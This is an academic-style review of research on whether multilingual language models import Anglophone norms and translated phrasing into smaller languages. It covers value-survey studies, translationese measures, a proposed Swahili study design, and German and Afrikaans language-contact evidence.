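*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put questions from Swiss popular votes to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which has only tens of thousands of speakers. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Same answer in all four languages | "Yes" in German | "Yes" in Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 46% |
| Claude | 93.8% | 50% | 48% |
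| DeepSeek | 81.2% | 54% | 58% |
| Llama | 58.3% | 65% | 58% |
| Mistral | 50.0% | 17% | 82% |

Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% rests on about 28 answers and the model's swing is less dramatic than it looks. Llama's inconsistency came mainly from Italian, where it answered "yes" 94% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Claude hardly changed their answers, even in Romansh. Near-identical answers in every language suggest a fixed set of views, but they don't show whose views they are.

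In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a different test. They gave 20 models short scenarios with two defensible choices, each representing one end of a value scale, such as religious to secular. Eleven models also took the test in Russian. Varying the conditions moved scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed much the same across roles, topics and languages. A model that was more secular than the others in English therefore tended to be more secular in Russian too.

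Using the local language can even weaken cultural differences in a model's answers. In Asseri and Asseri's *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), JEV, a model that chooses between options without writing text, answered a values questionnaire as matched Saudi and American characters. The Saudi and American characters' answers differed less in Arabic than in English. The researchers link this mainly to the language of the questions, not that of the character descriptions.

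### Three causes of the same verdict

Suppose that Kenyans rated divorce at 3 on the ten-point scale, Americans rated it at 7, and a model asked in Swahili also answered 7. At least three explanations would fit:

- The wording passed through English. The model learned its Swahili from translations, or works through English on the way to an answer, and the verdict came along.
- The opinions in the training data were mostly English. The model read many more American arguments about divorce than Kenyan ones, and can express them in perfectly idiomatic Swahili.
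- The developer trained one character for all languages. The assistant learned to be tolerant about private life, and behaves that way whoever asks.

Only the first explanation supports the third premise as stated. A survey score of 7 doesn't show that this explanation is the right one, because all three predict that score. An improved answer of 4 from the next version of the model wouldn't show it either, because the developer might have removed translated text, added Kenyan newspapers, or taught the assistant to respect local views.

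The easiest explanation for GPT-4o-mini's severity about fare-dodging is that it was trained not to condone rule-breaking. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, found another trait that probably comes from such training. They asked 13 models to judge people who described their own conflicts. Of these stories, 847 came from an English-language Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer behaved badly, and 1,048 came from a Chinese collection.

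The models blamed the writer in 39.6% of the Reddit stories, while the forum's users did so in 53.6%. The models blamed the writer in 29.7% of the Chinese stories, compared with 50% in the human judgements. Users of the English-language forum were harsher than the models, so the models' leniency is unlikely to be an Anglophone norm carried into Chinese.

The same study offers the best evidence that a route through English can change a verdict. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend until she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it read the story in English and sided with them when it read the Chinese translation. To find out why, the researchers varied the language of the story separately from the language in which the model wrote out its reasoning. With *Y* as the share of stories in which a model blames the writer, the effect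 of the reasoning language is:

effect = ½ × (|*Y*(English story, Chinese reasoning) − *Y*(English story, English reasoning)| + |*Y*(Chinese story, Chinese reasoning) − *Y*(Chinese story, English reasoning)|)

They calculated the effect of the story's language in the same way, holding the reasoning language constant. Across the nine models that completed all four combinations, the reasoning language shifted the results by 7.2 percentage points on average, and the story's language shifted them by 3.5. Using Google Translate instead of language models to translate the stories produced a similar ratio.

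Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, failed to reason in Chinese even when told to. If a model reasons in English about a question in Chinese, the English reasoning could affect its verdict without leaving any translationese in the Chinese answer.

The experiment is limited evidence for imported norms. The formula ignores direction, so the 7.2-point figure measures how much verdicts moved, not whether they became more Anglophone. The study also covers only English and Chinese, which both have plenty of text. Separating the three explanations in a smaller language would require changing one possible cause while keeping the others constant.

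### What value surveys leave out

National teams translate the World Values Survey from an English master questionnaire. The word "justifiable" poses the same problem as "fair". Polish *usprawiedliwić*, for example, can mean "excuse" as well as "justify", and people may excuse an action they wouldn't defend. In the study by Vicario and colleagues, the public and the model at least answered questions with the same wording. Rystrøm and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate their prompts from English and then checked the translations, so the models and the survey's respondents did not answer the same text.

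A national average can also hide disagreement among speakers. If half a country rates divorce at 1 and the other half at 10, a model that answers 5.5 would match the average and score perfectly on this measure, even though nobody in the country holds that opinion. Bagheri Nezhad cites a survey of 105 tests of cultural fit, which found that the tests concentrate on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories.

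The same language can be spoken in several countries. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) therefore names the country in the prompt, so that a model can answer differently for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. This tests whether the model can adopt a country's views on request, but people asking for advice in Arabic seldom state their nationality, and the answer then depends on the model's defaults.

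Finally, a model's questionnaire answers may not predict what it writes elsewhere. Didenko and colleagues cite a study, STONIC, which compared models' answers to a values questionnaire with their completions of descriptions of everyday situations. The median correlation was 0.04, so the two were practically unrelated. They also cite an experiment in which GPT-4 picked the option in one position up to 92% of the time, whatever the option said. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a score of 7 for divorce whether a model would encourage an unhappy wife in Mombasa to leave her husband. They would have to ask it for advice in Swahili and read the answers.

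## Testing whether translated style and imported norms go together

Asking a model for advice in Swahili would show which norms its answers assume, but not whether those norms are related to translated phrasing. Corpus studies score style and value surveys score norms, but testing whether the two go together requires both scores for the same texts.

### Four combinations of style and content

The first line of a Swedish job application can show how style and content vary separately. Suppose Swedish employers expect modesty and American employers expect self-promotion. The unidiomatic article in *jag är en översättare* ("I am a translator") is the mark of translation.

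| | Local content | Anglophone content |
|---|---|---|
| Native style | *Jag är översättare och har arbetat med medicinska texter i tio år.* | *Jag är översättare, och ni hittar ingen bättre.* |
| Translated style | *Jag är en översättare och har arbetat med medicinska texter i tio år.* | *Jag är en översättare, och ni hittar ingen bättre.* |
| Meaning | "I am a translator and have worked with medical texts for ten years." | "I am a translator, and you won't find a better one." |

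A translationese classifier could detect the extra *en* but would miss the boast, while a Swede rating the sentences for modesty would notice the boast and could ignore the *en*. If model text fell evenly into the four cells, its style would not help predict its norms. If the third premise is right, idiomatic text should mostly have local content and translated-sounding text mostly Anglophone content.

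### The base-rate problem

The Pashto classifier that Valentini and colleagues trained correctly labeled 87.5% of the human-written test passages, half of which were translations. In a collection with a smaller share of translations, a smaller proportion of its "translated" labels would be correct. If 200 of 2,000 passages were translations and the classifier were right 87.5% of the time on both kinds, it would label 400 passages "translated", and 175 of those labels would be correct.

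| | Translated | Native | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "translated" | 175 | 225 | 400 |
| Labelled "native" | 25 | 1,575 | 1,600 |
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

Only 175 of the 400 passages labelled "translated" are translations, or about 44%. For a base rate *p* and an accuracy *q* on both kinds of text, the formula is:

share of "translated" labels that are correct = *pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

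With the 99.79% accuracy of the German classifier, the share would be 98%.

Wrong labels also make a link between style and norms look weaker than it is. Suppose that 60% of the translated passages express an Anglophone norm and 20% of the native ones do, a gap of 40 points. Among the passages labelled "translated", the rate would be (175 × 0.6 + 225 × 0.2) / 400, or 37.5%. Among the others, it would be 20.6%. A researcher who relied on the labels would find a gap of only 17 points.

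A graded score avoids forcing each text into one of two classes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translationese-index*, argue that a translation can read like native text and that untranslated text can be unnatural, so they measure degrees of translationese. They had language models translate the same English passages into Chinese twice, once literally and once idiomatically. They then trained one copy of a small model on the literal versions and another on the idiomatic ones. The index compares how probable the two copies find a translation:

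index = log P(translation, given the source; literal copy) − log P(translation, given the source; idiomatic copy)

The subject and genre of a passage affect both probabilities in much the same way, so their effects should largely cancel out. After training on passages from *Oliver Twist*, the index separated literal from idiomatic Chinese translations of other texts with at least 90% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 79% for German and 82% for French. For ordinary machine translations, the index's correlation with expert ratings was only 0.418. The index also requires a source text, which a chatbot's own answer lacks, so researchers would have to adapt and retest it.

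### A design that measures both

A full study could use Swahili as Tanzanians write it, and proceed as follows:

1. Researchers put open questions to people in Tanzania and in several English-speaking countries. One might be whether a woman should take a job abroad while her parents are aging. The researchers keep only the points on which the groups clearly differ, such as whether the decision is hers alone. Without this step, the norm score could simply reflect their own stereotypes.
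2. Native speakers write the final prompts in Swahili from a description of each situation, without seeing an English version.
3. The researchers collect the four kinds of text in the table below, matched for length and topic.
4. They give each text a style score. A classifier based on word frequencies needs long samples, so they may have to combine several answers by the same model.
5. A native speaker who takes no further part reduces each answer to a plain list, in Swahili, of its recommendations and reasons.
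6. Other native speakers, who see only these summaries, code each point as local, Anglophone or neither. The norm score is the percentage of points coded as Anglophone.

| Text | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Answers by native speakers of Swahili | Show the local level of both scores |
| Models' direct answers in Swahili | The text under test |
| The same models' English answers, translated into Swahili | Show the effect of a complete detour through English |
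| Answers by native speakers of Turkish, translated into Swahili | Separate the effect of translation from that of English |

The Turkish answers matter because translation from any language leaves traces in the text. Kunz trained models on English text translated from 24 languages, and each predicted native English less accurately than a model trained on native English did. If the translated Turkish answers have a high style score and a low norm score, translation alone does not give a text Anglophone norms. The researchers should also code the Turkish and English originals, since a translator can change the advice along with the wording.

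These four kinds of text leave two combinations of style and content without a reliable example. Translating the Tanzanians' answers into English and back would give local content in translated style. Having a Swahili editor rewrite the translated English answers but keep the advice would give Anglophone content in native style. Both sets would also help test whether the scores measure what they should. If they do, the round-trip translation should raise the style score, the editing should lower it, and neither should change the norm score.

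A direct test of whether translated style and imported norms go together needs prompts that are all in the same language. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish made the values expressed by nearly all of 26 models less like those of the local population. Even models specialized in Arabic did worse. The results don't show whether the cause was poor cultural understanding or weak command of the languages. The prompt language can also change how natural a model's text is, as Guo and colleagues found for Chinese. Mixing prompt languages could therefore produce a correlation between style and norms that came entirely from the prompts.

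The summaries are meant to keep style from influencing the norm ratings. A rater who reads clumsy Swahili may assume that the text is foreign and then find foreign values in it. As a check, the raters could guess whether the original of each summary was written by a Tanzanian, written by a model or translated. If they did much better than chance on summaries with the same advice, the summaries would still contain some of the original style.

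*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) is a precedent for scoring short statements of content. Models stated the morals of stories in several languages, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the morals with categories from a standard list of human values. The two models disagreed on some labels, which is a reason to use several human raters. In the Swahili study, the raters should read Swahili, because translating the summaries into English could add the English influence being tested.

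However, a neutral summary removes greetings, forms of address and the directness of a request, because these depend on wording. The design can test whether moral advice goes with translated style, but testing conversational conventions would require ratings of the full text.

### Relating the two scores

The main analysis should use only the models' direct answers. Adding the translated English answers would make a correlation almost certain, because they combine Anglophone content with translated wording by design. For the direct answers, the regression is:

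norm score = *a* + *b* × style score + model effect + prompt effect + error

The model effect allows for some models giving more Anglophone answers than others on every question, and the prompt effect allows for some questions drawing more Anglophone answers from every model. The slope *b* is the expected change in the norm score for each additional point of style score, holding the model and the prompt constant.

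The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate why these effects matter. Two models each answer two questions twice. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean a more translated style or more Anglophone norms.

| Model and question | First answer: style, norm | Second answer: style, norm |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, job abroad | 60, 69 | 80, 71 |
| Model A, lending money | 50, 49 | 70, 51 |
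| Model B, job abroad | 30, 39 | 50, 41 |
| Model B, lending money | 20, 19 | 40, 21 |

In the full regression, which accounts for model and question, the slope of Anglophone norms on translated style is only 0.10. Within each row, 20 more points of style go with only 2 more points of norms. A regression that leaves out model and question gives a slope of 0.81, mostly because Model A scores higher on both measures.

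A positive slope would still not prove that translated style leads to imported norms, because the content may influence the style. For example, a model advising a woman in Swahili to "set boundaries" may translate the English phrase word for word, in which case the Anglophone advice would have produced the calque.

A slope near zero would not rule out a link either. If a model learned both its phrasing and its norms from translated training data, this might affect all its answers similarly, and the model effect would absorb the difference between that model and others. Errors in the style score also push the slope towards zero. The regression can show whether a model's more translated-sounding answers are also its more Anglophone ones, but researchers have to change the training data to find out whether translated data causes both.

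### What embeddings can measure

Another approach needs no raters. *Метрики культурно-семантической эквивалентности для больших языковых моделей* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural and semantic equivalence, applies it to Russian and Lingala, a Central African language. GPT-4o-mini translated 483 texts in each language into English and back. An embedding model, meant to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, then turned every text into a vector. The researchers compared the vectors before and after the round trip in three ways.

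| Measure | Russian | Lingala |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between a text and its back-translation (1 = same direction) | 0.922 | 0.329 |
| Average overlap between a text's 20 nearest neighbors before and after (1 = same neighbors) | 0.453 | 0.075 |
| Median shift along a line from "bad" to "good" | 0.003 | 0.036 |

The overlap is the number of shared neighbors divided by the number of distinct texts across the two lists. A typical Russian text therefore kept about 12 of its 20 neighbors, and a typical Lingala text about 3. For the last measure, the researchers averaged the vectors of words such as *malamu* ("good") and subtracted the average for words such as *mabe* ("bad"). They measured how far each text moved along the resulting direction.

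They conclude that passing Lingala text through English severely disrupts its meaning and shifts its moral tone. But the sample back-translation into Lingala is actually in Spanish, beginning *Mi retorné al país*. If GPT-4o-mini often returned the wrong language, the low Lingala scores would largely reflect that failure. Each Lingala document was also made by joining six consecutive lines from a collection of short texts, so many of them may have been incoherent before translation.

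Even with correct translations, these measures would provide limited evidence about imported norms. All the texts went through English, so the results can't show whether French would have had the same effect. A shift towards "good" is not a shift towards an Anglophone norm. An answer telling a woman to take the job abroad may also have a similar vector to one telling her to stay, because both discuss jobs, travel and parents.

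Researchers could draw a more relevant line from the average local summary to the average Anglophone one, using summaries that raters had already coded. They would then need to check it on questions not used to draw it.

### Remedies as experiments

Several groups have tried to make model text less like translation, and their methods could also be used to test whether translated style carries imported norms. If it does, a training method that changes only the style should change the norm score too.

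Guo and colleagues came close to changing style alone. They started with Chinese essays and answers that were not translations, and had a model produce a less natural version of each by translating it into English and back. They discarded pairs whose wording was too similar or too different. They then used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, to train Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 to favor the originals.

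The table shows the divergence from human writing before and after training, as a percentage. Lower values mean more natural writing. In these runs, each model produced its own back-translations.

| Model and task | Vocabulary | Syntax |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, essays | 34.89 → 35.06 | 12.63 → 12.59 |
| Llama 3.1, questions | 28.05 → 28.01 | 12.19 → 9.44 |
| Qwen2, essays | 41.45 → 40.60 | 22.66 → 22.41 |
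| Qwen2, questions | 28.09 → 26.92 | 12.25 → 11.19 |

The clearest gain was in Llama's syntax when it answered questions. The essays barely changed by these measures, though one about a ping-pong contest shows an improvement. Before training, Llama wrote that "the winner was announced", a passive that is common in English but rare in Chinese. After training, it wrote that the fastest person won. Scores on a test of Chinese knowledge rose very slightly, so the training did not damage the models' general abilities.

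The two texts in each pair have nearly the same content, so this training mainly rewards wording. That makes it a good way to test whether changing a model's style also changes the norms it expresses, but Guo and colleagues measured only linguistic form. Repeating the training in a smaller language would be difficult, since they found no suitable untranslated instruction data even for French. One multilingual collection yielded only 958 usable French examples.

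The Bavarian study by Lin and colleagues changed a single construction, the doubled article in phrases like *a recht a fidel Buam*. GPT-4 translated Bavarian Wikipedia articles into German. A program then searched the German for phrases with an indefinite article, an adjective and a noun, and doubled the article in the matching Bavarian phrase. It also added *sehr* ("very") to the German to keep the meanings the same. One model was trained on the altered pairs and another on the originals.

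The altered model doubled the article in all 200 German test phrases that contained a word like "very", and a native speaker preferred its version in 189 of them. It doubled the article in only four of 200 phrases without such a word. Training can therefore control one native construction quite precisely.

This does not test for imported norms, because the model only translated a German source, which determined the content. But the construction could help check the raters in a joint study. Researchers could insert it into half of a set of Bavarian answers and have native speakers score the full texts for norms. If the raters judged the altered answers less foreign in their values, they would be responding to style.

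### Fluent Norwegian with English reference answers

Samuel and colleagues wanted a Norwegian model that could follow instructions without training on translated answers. They started with NorMistral, which had been trained extensively on Norwegian text, and tuned it briefly on 1,000 English conversations. They then gave it translated prompts and had it write eight Norwegian answers to each. Another model, Mistral Nemo, graded the answers, and training made NorMistral more likely to produce the highly graded ones. Because NorMistral trained only on its own answers in this stage, it had no translated answers to imitate.

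For comparison, the researchers tuned a copy of the same model on translated answers to the same prompts. Five native speakers then compared the fluency of answers to 100 prompts. They preferred the model that had learned from its own answers in 67.5% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. They also preferred it to Mistral Nemo, the model that had served as its judge, in 91.8% of comparisons. In another test with eight judges, the fluency of the judge was almost uncorrelated with the fluency of the model trained with it (0.067).

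The grading could still have imported Anglophone content. Mistral Nemo received an English reference answer from the original dataset for each prompt. If that answer advised a woman to put her own goals first, a Norwegian answer with the same advice might earn a higher grade. The result would be native style with Anglophone content, which a fluency test is least able to detect.

The two Norwegian models therefore provide much of what is needed to test the third premise. Both learned from the same English answers, one by imitating translations of them and the other through grades. If translated wording carries norms, the model tuned on translations should have the higher norm score. If the norms come from the content of the English answers, both models could score high even though they differ in fluency.

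A third model would make the comparison fairer, because training a model to imitate an answer probably transfers more of the answer's content than grading the model against it. The third model could train on the same translated answers after Norwegian editors had made them idiomatic without changing the advice. Samuel and colleagues have published their fluency annotations, but they chose their prompts to produce long answers, and a test of norms would need questions on which Norwegians and English speakers tend to disagree.

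### Localized instruction data

In *MIDB* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), language experts revised 36,800 machine-translated training examples in 16 languages, changing style and content together. Localization accounted for 52.7% of the revisions, better translation for 24.4%, and corrections to the content for 22.9%.

Some of the localization was practical. For example, when a Japanese answer to a request for three common punctuation marks listed English ones, an expert replaced them with Japanese marks. Other changes were more extensive, since the guidelines allowed experts to restructure an example where religion, history or local media called for a different answer.

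The researchers trained a model called MIDB to make such revisions and applied it to a much larger translated dataset. They then tuned one copy of Llama 3 on the original dataset and another on the revised version, and tested both models on BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different cultures.

| Language | Correct answers, original data | Correct answers, revised data |
|---|---|---|
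| Arabic | 15.03% | 16.85% |
| Greek | 18.72% | 22.03% |
| Spanish | 25.00% | 28.49% |
| Indonesian | 20.62% | 25.30% |
| Korean | 18.50% | 24.19% |

The gains range from 1.8 to 5.7 percentage points, so revising translated data can improve a model's knowledge of local life. But knowing what Koreans eat for breakfast is different from giving advice that Koreans would find reasonable. The result also doesn't show which revisions helped. To test this, researchers could train one copy of the model on data with only the translation improved, another on data with only the content localized, and a third on data with both. If translated style leads a model to adopt imported norms, improving the translation alone should lower its score for imported norms.

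### Values before and after training

No known study has changed the style of a model's text in a smaller language and measured its norms before and after. Some studies have measured cultural knowledge or survey answers before and after training, but they did not measure style.

In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) tested what happens to local knowledge when developers try to make a model perform equally well in every language. They removed phrases such as "in Greece" from BLEnD questions, so the language was the only clue to the country. For example, a model that gives 911 as the emergency number in every language has lost local knowledge.

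The study's basic method was to tune Google's Gemma on 6,000 English instruction examples that Google Translate had put into six languages. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points on Global MMLU but fell on BLEnD. A second method, cross-lingual optimization, used the same translations but trained the model more strongly to transfer its English abilities. It raised accuracy on Global MMLU by 1.9 points and lowered it on BLEnD by 3.4, a larger drop than with the basic method.

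Since both methods used the same translated examples, the amount of translated text cannot explain why one lost more local knowledge. A third method, which involved no training on translations, shifted the model's internal vectors towards English while it was answering, and BLEnD scores fell again. A model can evidently lose local knowledge without learning translated phrasing, which counts against style as the only cause. But the questions were multiple-choice and tested knowledge, so the study does not establish whether the same is true of moral norms.

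Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova did measure values in *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024). They tested Google's mT5 in 13 languages on 237 fill-in-the-blank sentences that earlier researchers had derived from World Values Survey questions, such as whether it is "important" or "unimportant" to do interesting work. They then trained the model further on human translations of Wikipedia passages, the Bible or the Quran in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian, and repeated the test.

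Training on 2,000 sentences of scripture changed 9% to 43% of the answers, depending on the test language and the training text. On average, only 14% of the changes were unique to one training language. The researchers traced changes back to the most influential training sentences and found that fewer than 5% of these were translations of one another across the training languages. The researchers suggest that the meaning of the sentences may not be the main cause of the changes.

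Instability is at least as plausible a cause of this result as style. The main experiments used the smallest version of mT5, and versions of different sizes agreed on only about 80% of answers. If the model gives "important" and "unimportant" about the same probability, almost any further training could reverse its answer. A better test would train one copy on scripture translated from English and another on text originally written in Farsi, with the texts matched in subject and formality.

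A model's norms can also change without new text in the target language. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) describes training models on English data intended to bring their values closer to those of particular countries. When the researchers then asked survey questions in those countries' languages, the models' answers had generally moved closer to local opinion in those languages too. The training data contained no text in those languages, so it gave the models no examples of a more native style.

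## Whether readers and languages take up what the text carries

The fourth premise is that readers, or the language as a whole, adopt what the text carries. A chatbot's Swahili could be full of Anglophone norms without changing anyone who reads it. Linguists have studied a version of this question for decades, using human translations.

Redelinghuys (2019), in *Language contact and change through translation in Afrikaans and South African English*, describes the linguist Lars Johanson's stages by which a language adopts a foreign form. Individual speakers copy the form occasionally, some make it a habit, the community accepts it as normal, and finally people who know no other language use it. Many forms never reach the last stage. In South African English, for example, only bilinguals with a strong command of Afrikaans use "now" as an emphasizer in the Afrikaans way. When a chatbot writes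 *en fånig sak hände*, the phrase has not reached even the first stage, because no Swede has used it.

### The prestige condition

Toury expected cultures to tolerate interference from a prestigious language most when their own language is minor or weak. On this account, an Icelandic publisher might keep English sentence patterns in a translated book, while an American publisher would edit out Icelandic ones. Pym, another translation scholar, notes that Toury's laws describe probabilities, which vary with social conditions.

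Redelinghuys cites the linguist Yaron Matras, who argues that bilinguals sometimes imitate a more powerful community to gain status, even when their own language already has a word for the thing.

The state of the receiving culture also matters. Even-Zohar (1987) argues in *The Position of Translated Literature* that translations shape a literature most when it is young, when it is peripheral or weak, or when it has reached a turning point or crisis. Many smaller languages meet at least one of these conditions. German, the language with the most detailed evidence, less clearly meets any of them.

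It is uncertain how the prestige condition applies to chatbots. A reader of a translated American novel knows where the book comes from, but nothing marks a chatbot's Swahili answer as English in origin. The answer may still have some prestige if the reader regards the chatbot as well informed.

### Did translations from English change German?

From 1999, a Hamburg University project led by House examined whether translations from English were changing how Germans write. The researchers expected German texts to address their readers more, leave more unsaid, pack less information into each sentence and use looser word order. These are conventions of writing, so the project comes closer to testing the fourth premise than a count of loanwords would.

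By 2006, the collection held about 550 texts and 800,000 words, including popular science articles and business texts. For popular science, the team compared English originals, their German translations and articles written in German, from 1978–1982 and from 1999–2002. House reported these changes between the two periods:

| Feature | German translations | Articles written in German |
|---|---|---|
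| Words for the writer and reader ("I", "we", "you") | Doubled, nearly reaching the English level | Doubled, but stayed much rarer |
| Sentences starting with *und* ("and") | Rose above the English level | Rose less |
| Particles and modal words, such as "perhaps" | Rose considerably | Rose considerably, to a lower level |
| Linking words such as *dazu* and *dafür* ("for this") | Hardly changed | Rose |

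The first two rows are consistent with English influence. The third is harder to explain that way, because German particles have no direct English equivalents for a translator to copy. House suggests an indirect effect, with translators using the particles to recreate the conversational tone of the English. In the last row, German writers changed in a way that the translations did not.

With only two periods, it is also hard to tell which texts changed first. In *How translations from English shape the genre of popular scientific writing*, Becher, House and Kranich describe translators copying the "prestigious English model" and German authors then following them. But magazines may have wanted a chattier style for their own reasons, in which case translators and authors would both have changed without influencing each other.

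House's team also read French translations of popular science and Spanish translations of business texts. These followed the English less closely, and the Spanish ones addressed readers more formally. English presumably had prestige in France and Spain too, so prestige alone does not predict how much interference a culture accepts. But the team did not track change over time in this part of the work.

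### One habit that spread and several that did not

The clearest candidate for a habit German borrowed from English is starting a sentence with "but". Translators increasingly rendered it with *aber* or *doch* at the start of the German sentence, and German authors also began to start sentences with these words more often. Modal verbs such as "may" and "must" showed no such convergence. In *Convergence and divergence of communicative norms through language contact in translation*, Becher, House and Kranich suggest that bilinguals carry over the English use of "but" because they treat it as equivalent to *aber*, whereas they perceive the two languages' ways of expressing modality as too different to be equivalent. In *Linking constructions in English and German popular science texts*, House also found substantial differences in how the two languages use linking phrases, which may block English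 influence.

Changes in how translators render "although" in German are easy to misread. Translators can use *obwohl*, which sends the verb to the end of its clause, or two main clauses joined by a word for "but". Bisiada (2016), in *Structural effects of English–German language contact in translation on concessive constructions*, reports Viktor Becher's figures for popular science. The share of translations with an *obwohl*-type clause fell from 55% to 19%, while the share with two main clauses rose from 27% to 59%.

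German authors already preferred two main clauses, so Becher suggested that the translators had moved towards ordinary German usage rather than towards English word order.

Bisiada repeated the test with the German edition of the *Harvard Business Review*, comparing issues from 1982–83 and 2008. In the translations, the share of clauses with conjunctions like *obwohl* ("although") fell from 63% to 43%. These conjunctions became more frequent in the articles written in German, so the decline had not spread beyond translation. Sentences starting with "but" did seem to spread, as they had in popular science.

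Bisiada also obtained translators' pre-publication manuscripts. In one, the translator had written two main clauses, which an editor replaced with an *obwohl* clause. A published translation therefore reflects the editor's preferences as well as the translator's, and researchers cannot separate the two using only a corpus of published texts.

Even the spread of sentence-initial "but" does not prove that translations caused it. *Assessing the impact of translations on English-German language contact* (2011) discusses how little a corpus study can establish about direct effects, and Bisiada notes that Germans could have picked up the habit by reading English. The Hamburg researchers eventually concluded that English had left clear traces in the translations, but that translation had only marginally influenced popular science originally written in German.

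### Afrikaans and Pennsylvania German

Translation seems more likely to change Afrikaans, because the language has been in contact with English for more than a century. Redelinghuys compared possessives and modal verbs in original and translated texts in both languages from 1910 to 2016, and found limited evidence that translation had changed either language. Redelinghuys attributes this to the translators, who knew the norms of the language they were writing in and adapted their texts to those norms.

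*Translation* (2008) reports a different result for Pennsylvania German, a minority language in the United States. It found that long-term translating between a dominant language and a receding one leads speakers to reshape the receding language's grammar to resemble the dominant one's. It also found that translating can help preserve older constructions, because people who are translating sometimes attempt ones that their community has stopped using.

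Redelinghuys also cites research on Old Kanembu, a written language used from the seventeenth to the nineteenth century for reciting interpretations of the Quran. Its Arabic-influenced constructions affected the community's spoken language.

These cases suggest that the German results may understate the risk for smaller languages. They also show that the risk depends heavily on the translator. The models that Kunz and colleagues tested did not reliably prefer idiomatic Swedish to translationese, so they cannot be expected to filter out English patterns as the Afrikaans translators did.

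### Indians and Americans writing with suggestions

Language models can affect writing more directly than translations do, by proposing the next words. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) studied this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and an e-mail asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key.

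They compared the texts by turning each into a vector, and also trained a program to tell Indian texts from American ones.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Program's accuracy, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Program's accuracy, e-mails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Average time per text, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
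| Average time per text, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |

The e-mails are the most informative, because they contain few foods or festivals that would reveal the writer's country. The researchers compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones to find the direction of the change. The suggestions moved Indian writing towards American writing more than they moved American writing towards Indian writing, though both effects were small. Grammar correction did not explain the change, since the suggestions did not significantly reduce grammatical errors in the Indian texts.

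The model's first suggestion for a favorite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Three texts that Indian participants wrote with suggestions named sushi as a favorite, while none written without suggestions did. But the share choosing Christmas barely changed, from 3 of 24 without suggestions to 5 of 36 with them, and most participants kept typing instead of accepting the first suggestion.

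The descriptions may have changed more than the choices. One Indian participant writing without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". The second text still had local details, such as painting the house to welcome prosperity. The researchers did not count how often such details disappeared.

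On average, GPT-4o supplied 53% of the characters in an Indian participant's text and 42% in an American's. Texts partly written by the same model will resemble each other. The experiment therefore shows that people accept a model's words, but not that they later write differently on their own. To test that, the researchers would have had to ask participants for another text without suggestions.

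Writing with a model can also change people's attitudes. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people who wrote with an opinionated model shifted towards its views. That model promoted a particular opinion, which is a stronger intervention than an assistant that treats Christmas as the default holiday.

The Indian–American study bears only indirectly on the fourth premise because all its participants wrote in English, with no translation into a smaller language. *Diversity and Homogenisation in Generative AI Translation* (Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove, 2026) reviews studies that found words favored by chatbots, such as "delve", becoming more common in medical abstracts, and similar patterns in conference talks and other speech. These studies track English vocabulary, so they too are only indirect evidence about whether speakers of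 Icelandic or Swahili adopt English norms.

A comparable study in Icelandic could give half of a group of volunteers a chatbot for several months, then ask all the volunteers to write letters and give advice without it. If the chatbot users had adopted its phrasing but gave the same advice as the others, they would have taken up its style without its norms.

### When models learn from model text

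A phrase can also become common without any speaker adopting it. Someone publishes a model's text, a crawler collects the page, and a developer trains the next model on it. If the first model overused a phrase, that phrase appears more often in the second model's training data, and the second model may overuse it further.

Small Wikipedias are particularly vulnerable because a few people can fill one with text that hardly anyone checks. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025 that Kenneth Wehr, who ran the Greenlandic edition, found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of its articles, often with machine translation. Wehr asked Wikimedia to close the edition, and its language committee agreed. Wikipedia supplies much of the text in many small languages, so bad articles can make up a noticeable part of what a model learns.

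Test data can have the same problem. Abdulmumin and colleagues (2024) found that much of the Hausa in FLORES, a collection of sentences for testing translation systems, appears to be machine output, and that some of it is ungrammatical. A developer who tests a Hausa system against those sentences gives it a higher score for resembling earlier machine output.

A simple calculation shows why the share of model text matters. Suppose that Swedes use a *sak* phrase in 10% of the places where it would fit, and that every model uses it 10 percentage points more often than its training text does. If half of the next training text comes from the model, the phrase's share in that text is the average of 10% and 20%, or 15%. In the following round it is 17.5%, and it eventually levels off at 20%. In general:

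long-run share = *n* + *d* × *m* / (1 − *m*)

Here *n* is the share in native text, *d* is what each model adds, and *m* is the proportion of training text that comes from models.

| Model text in the training data | Long-run share of the phrase |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 50% |

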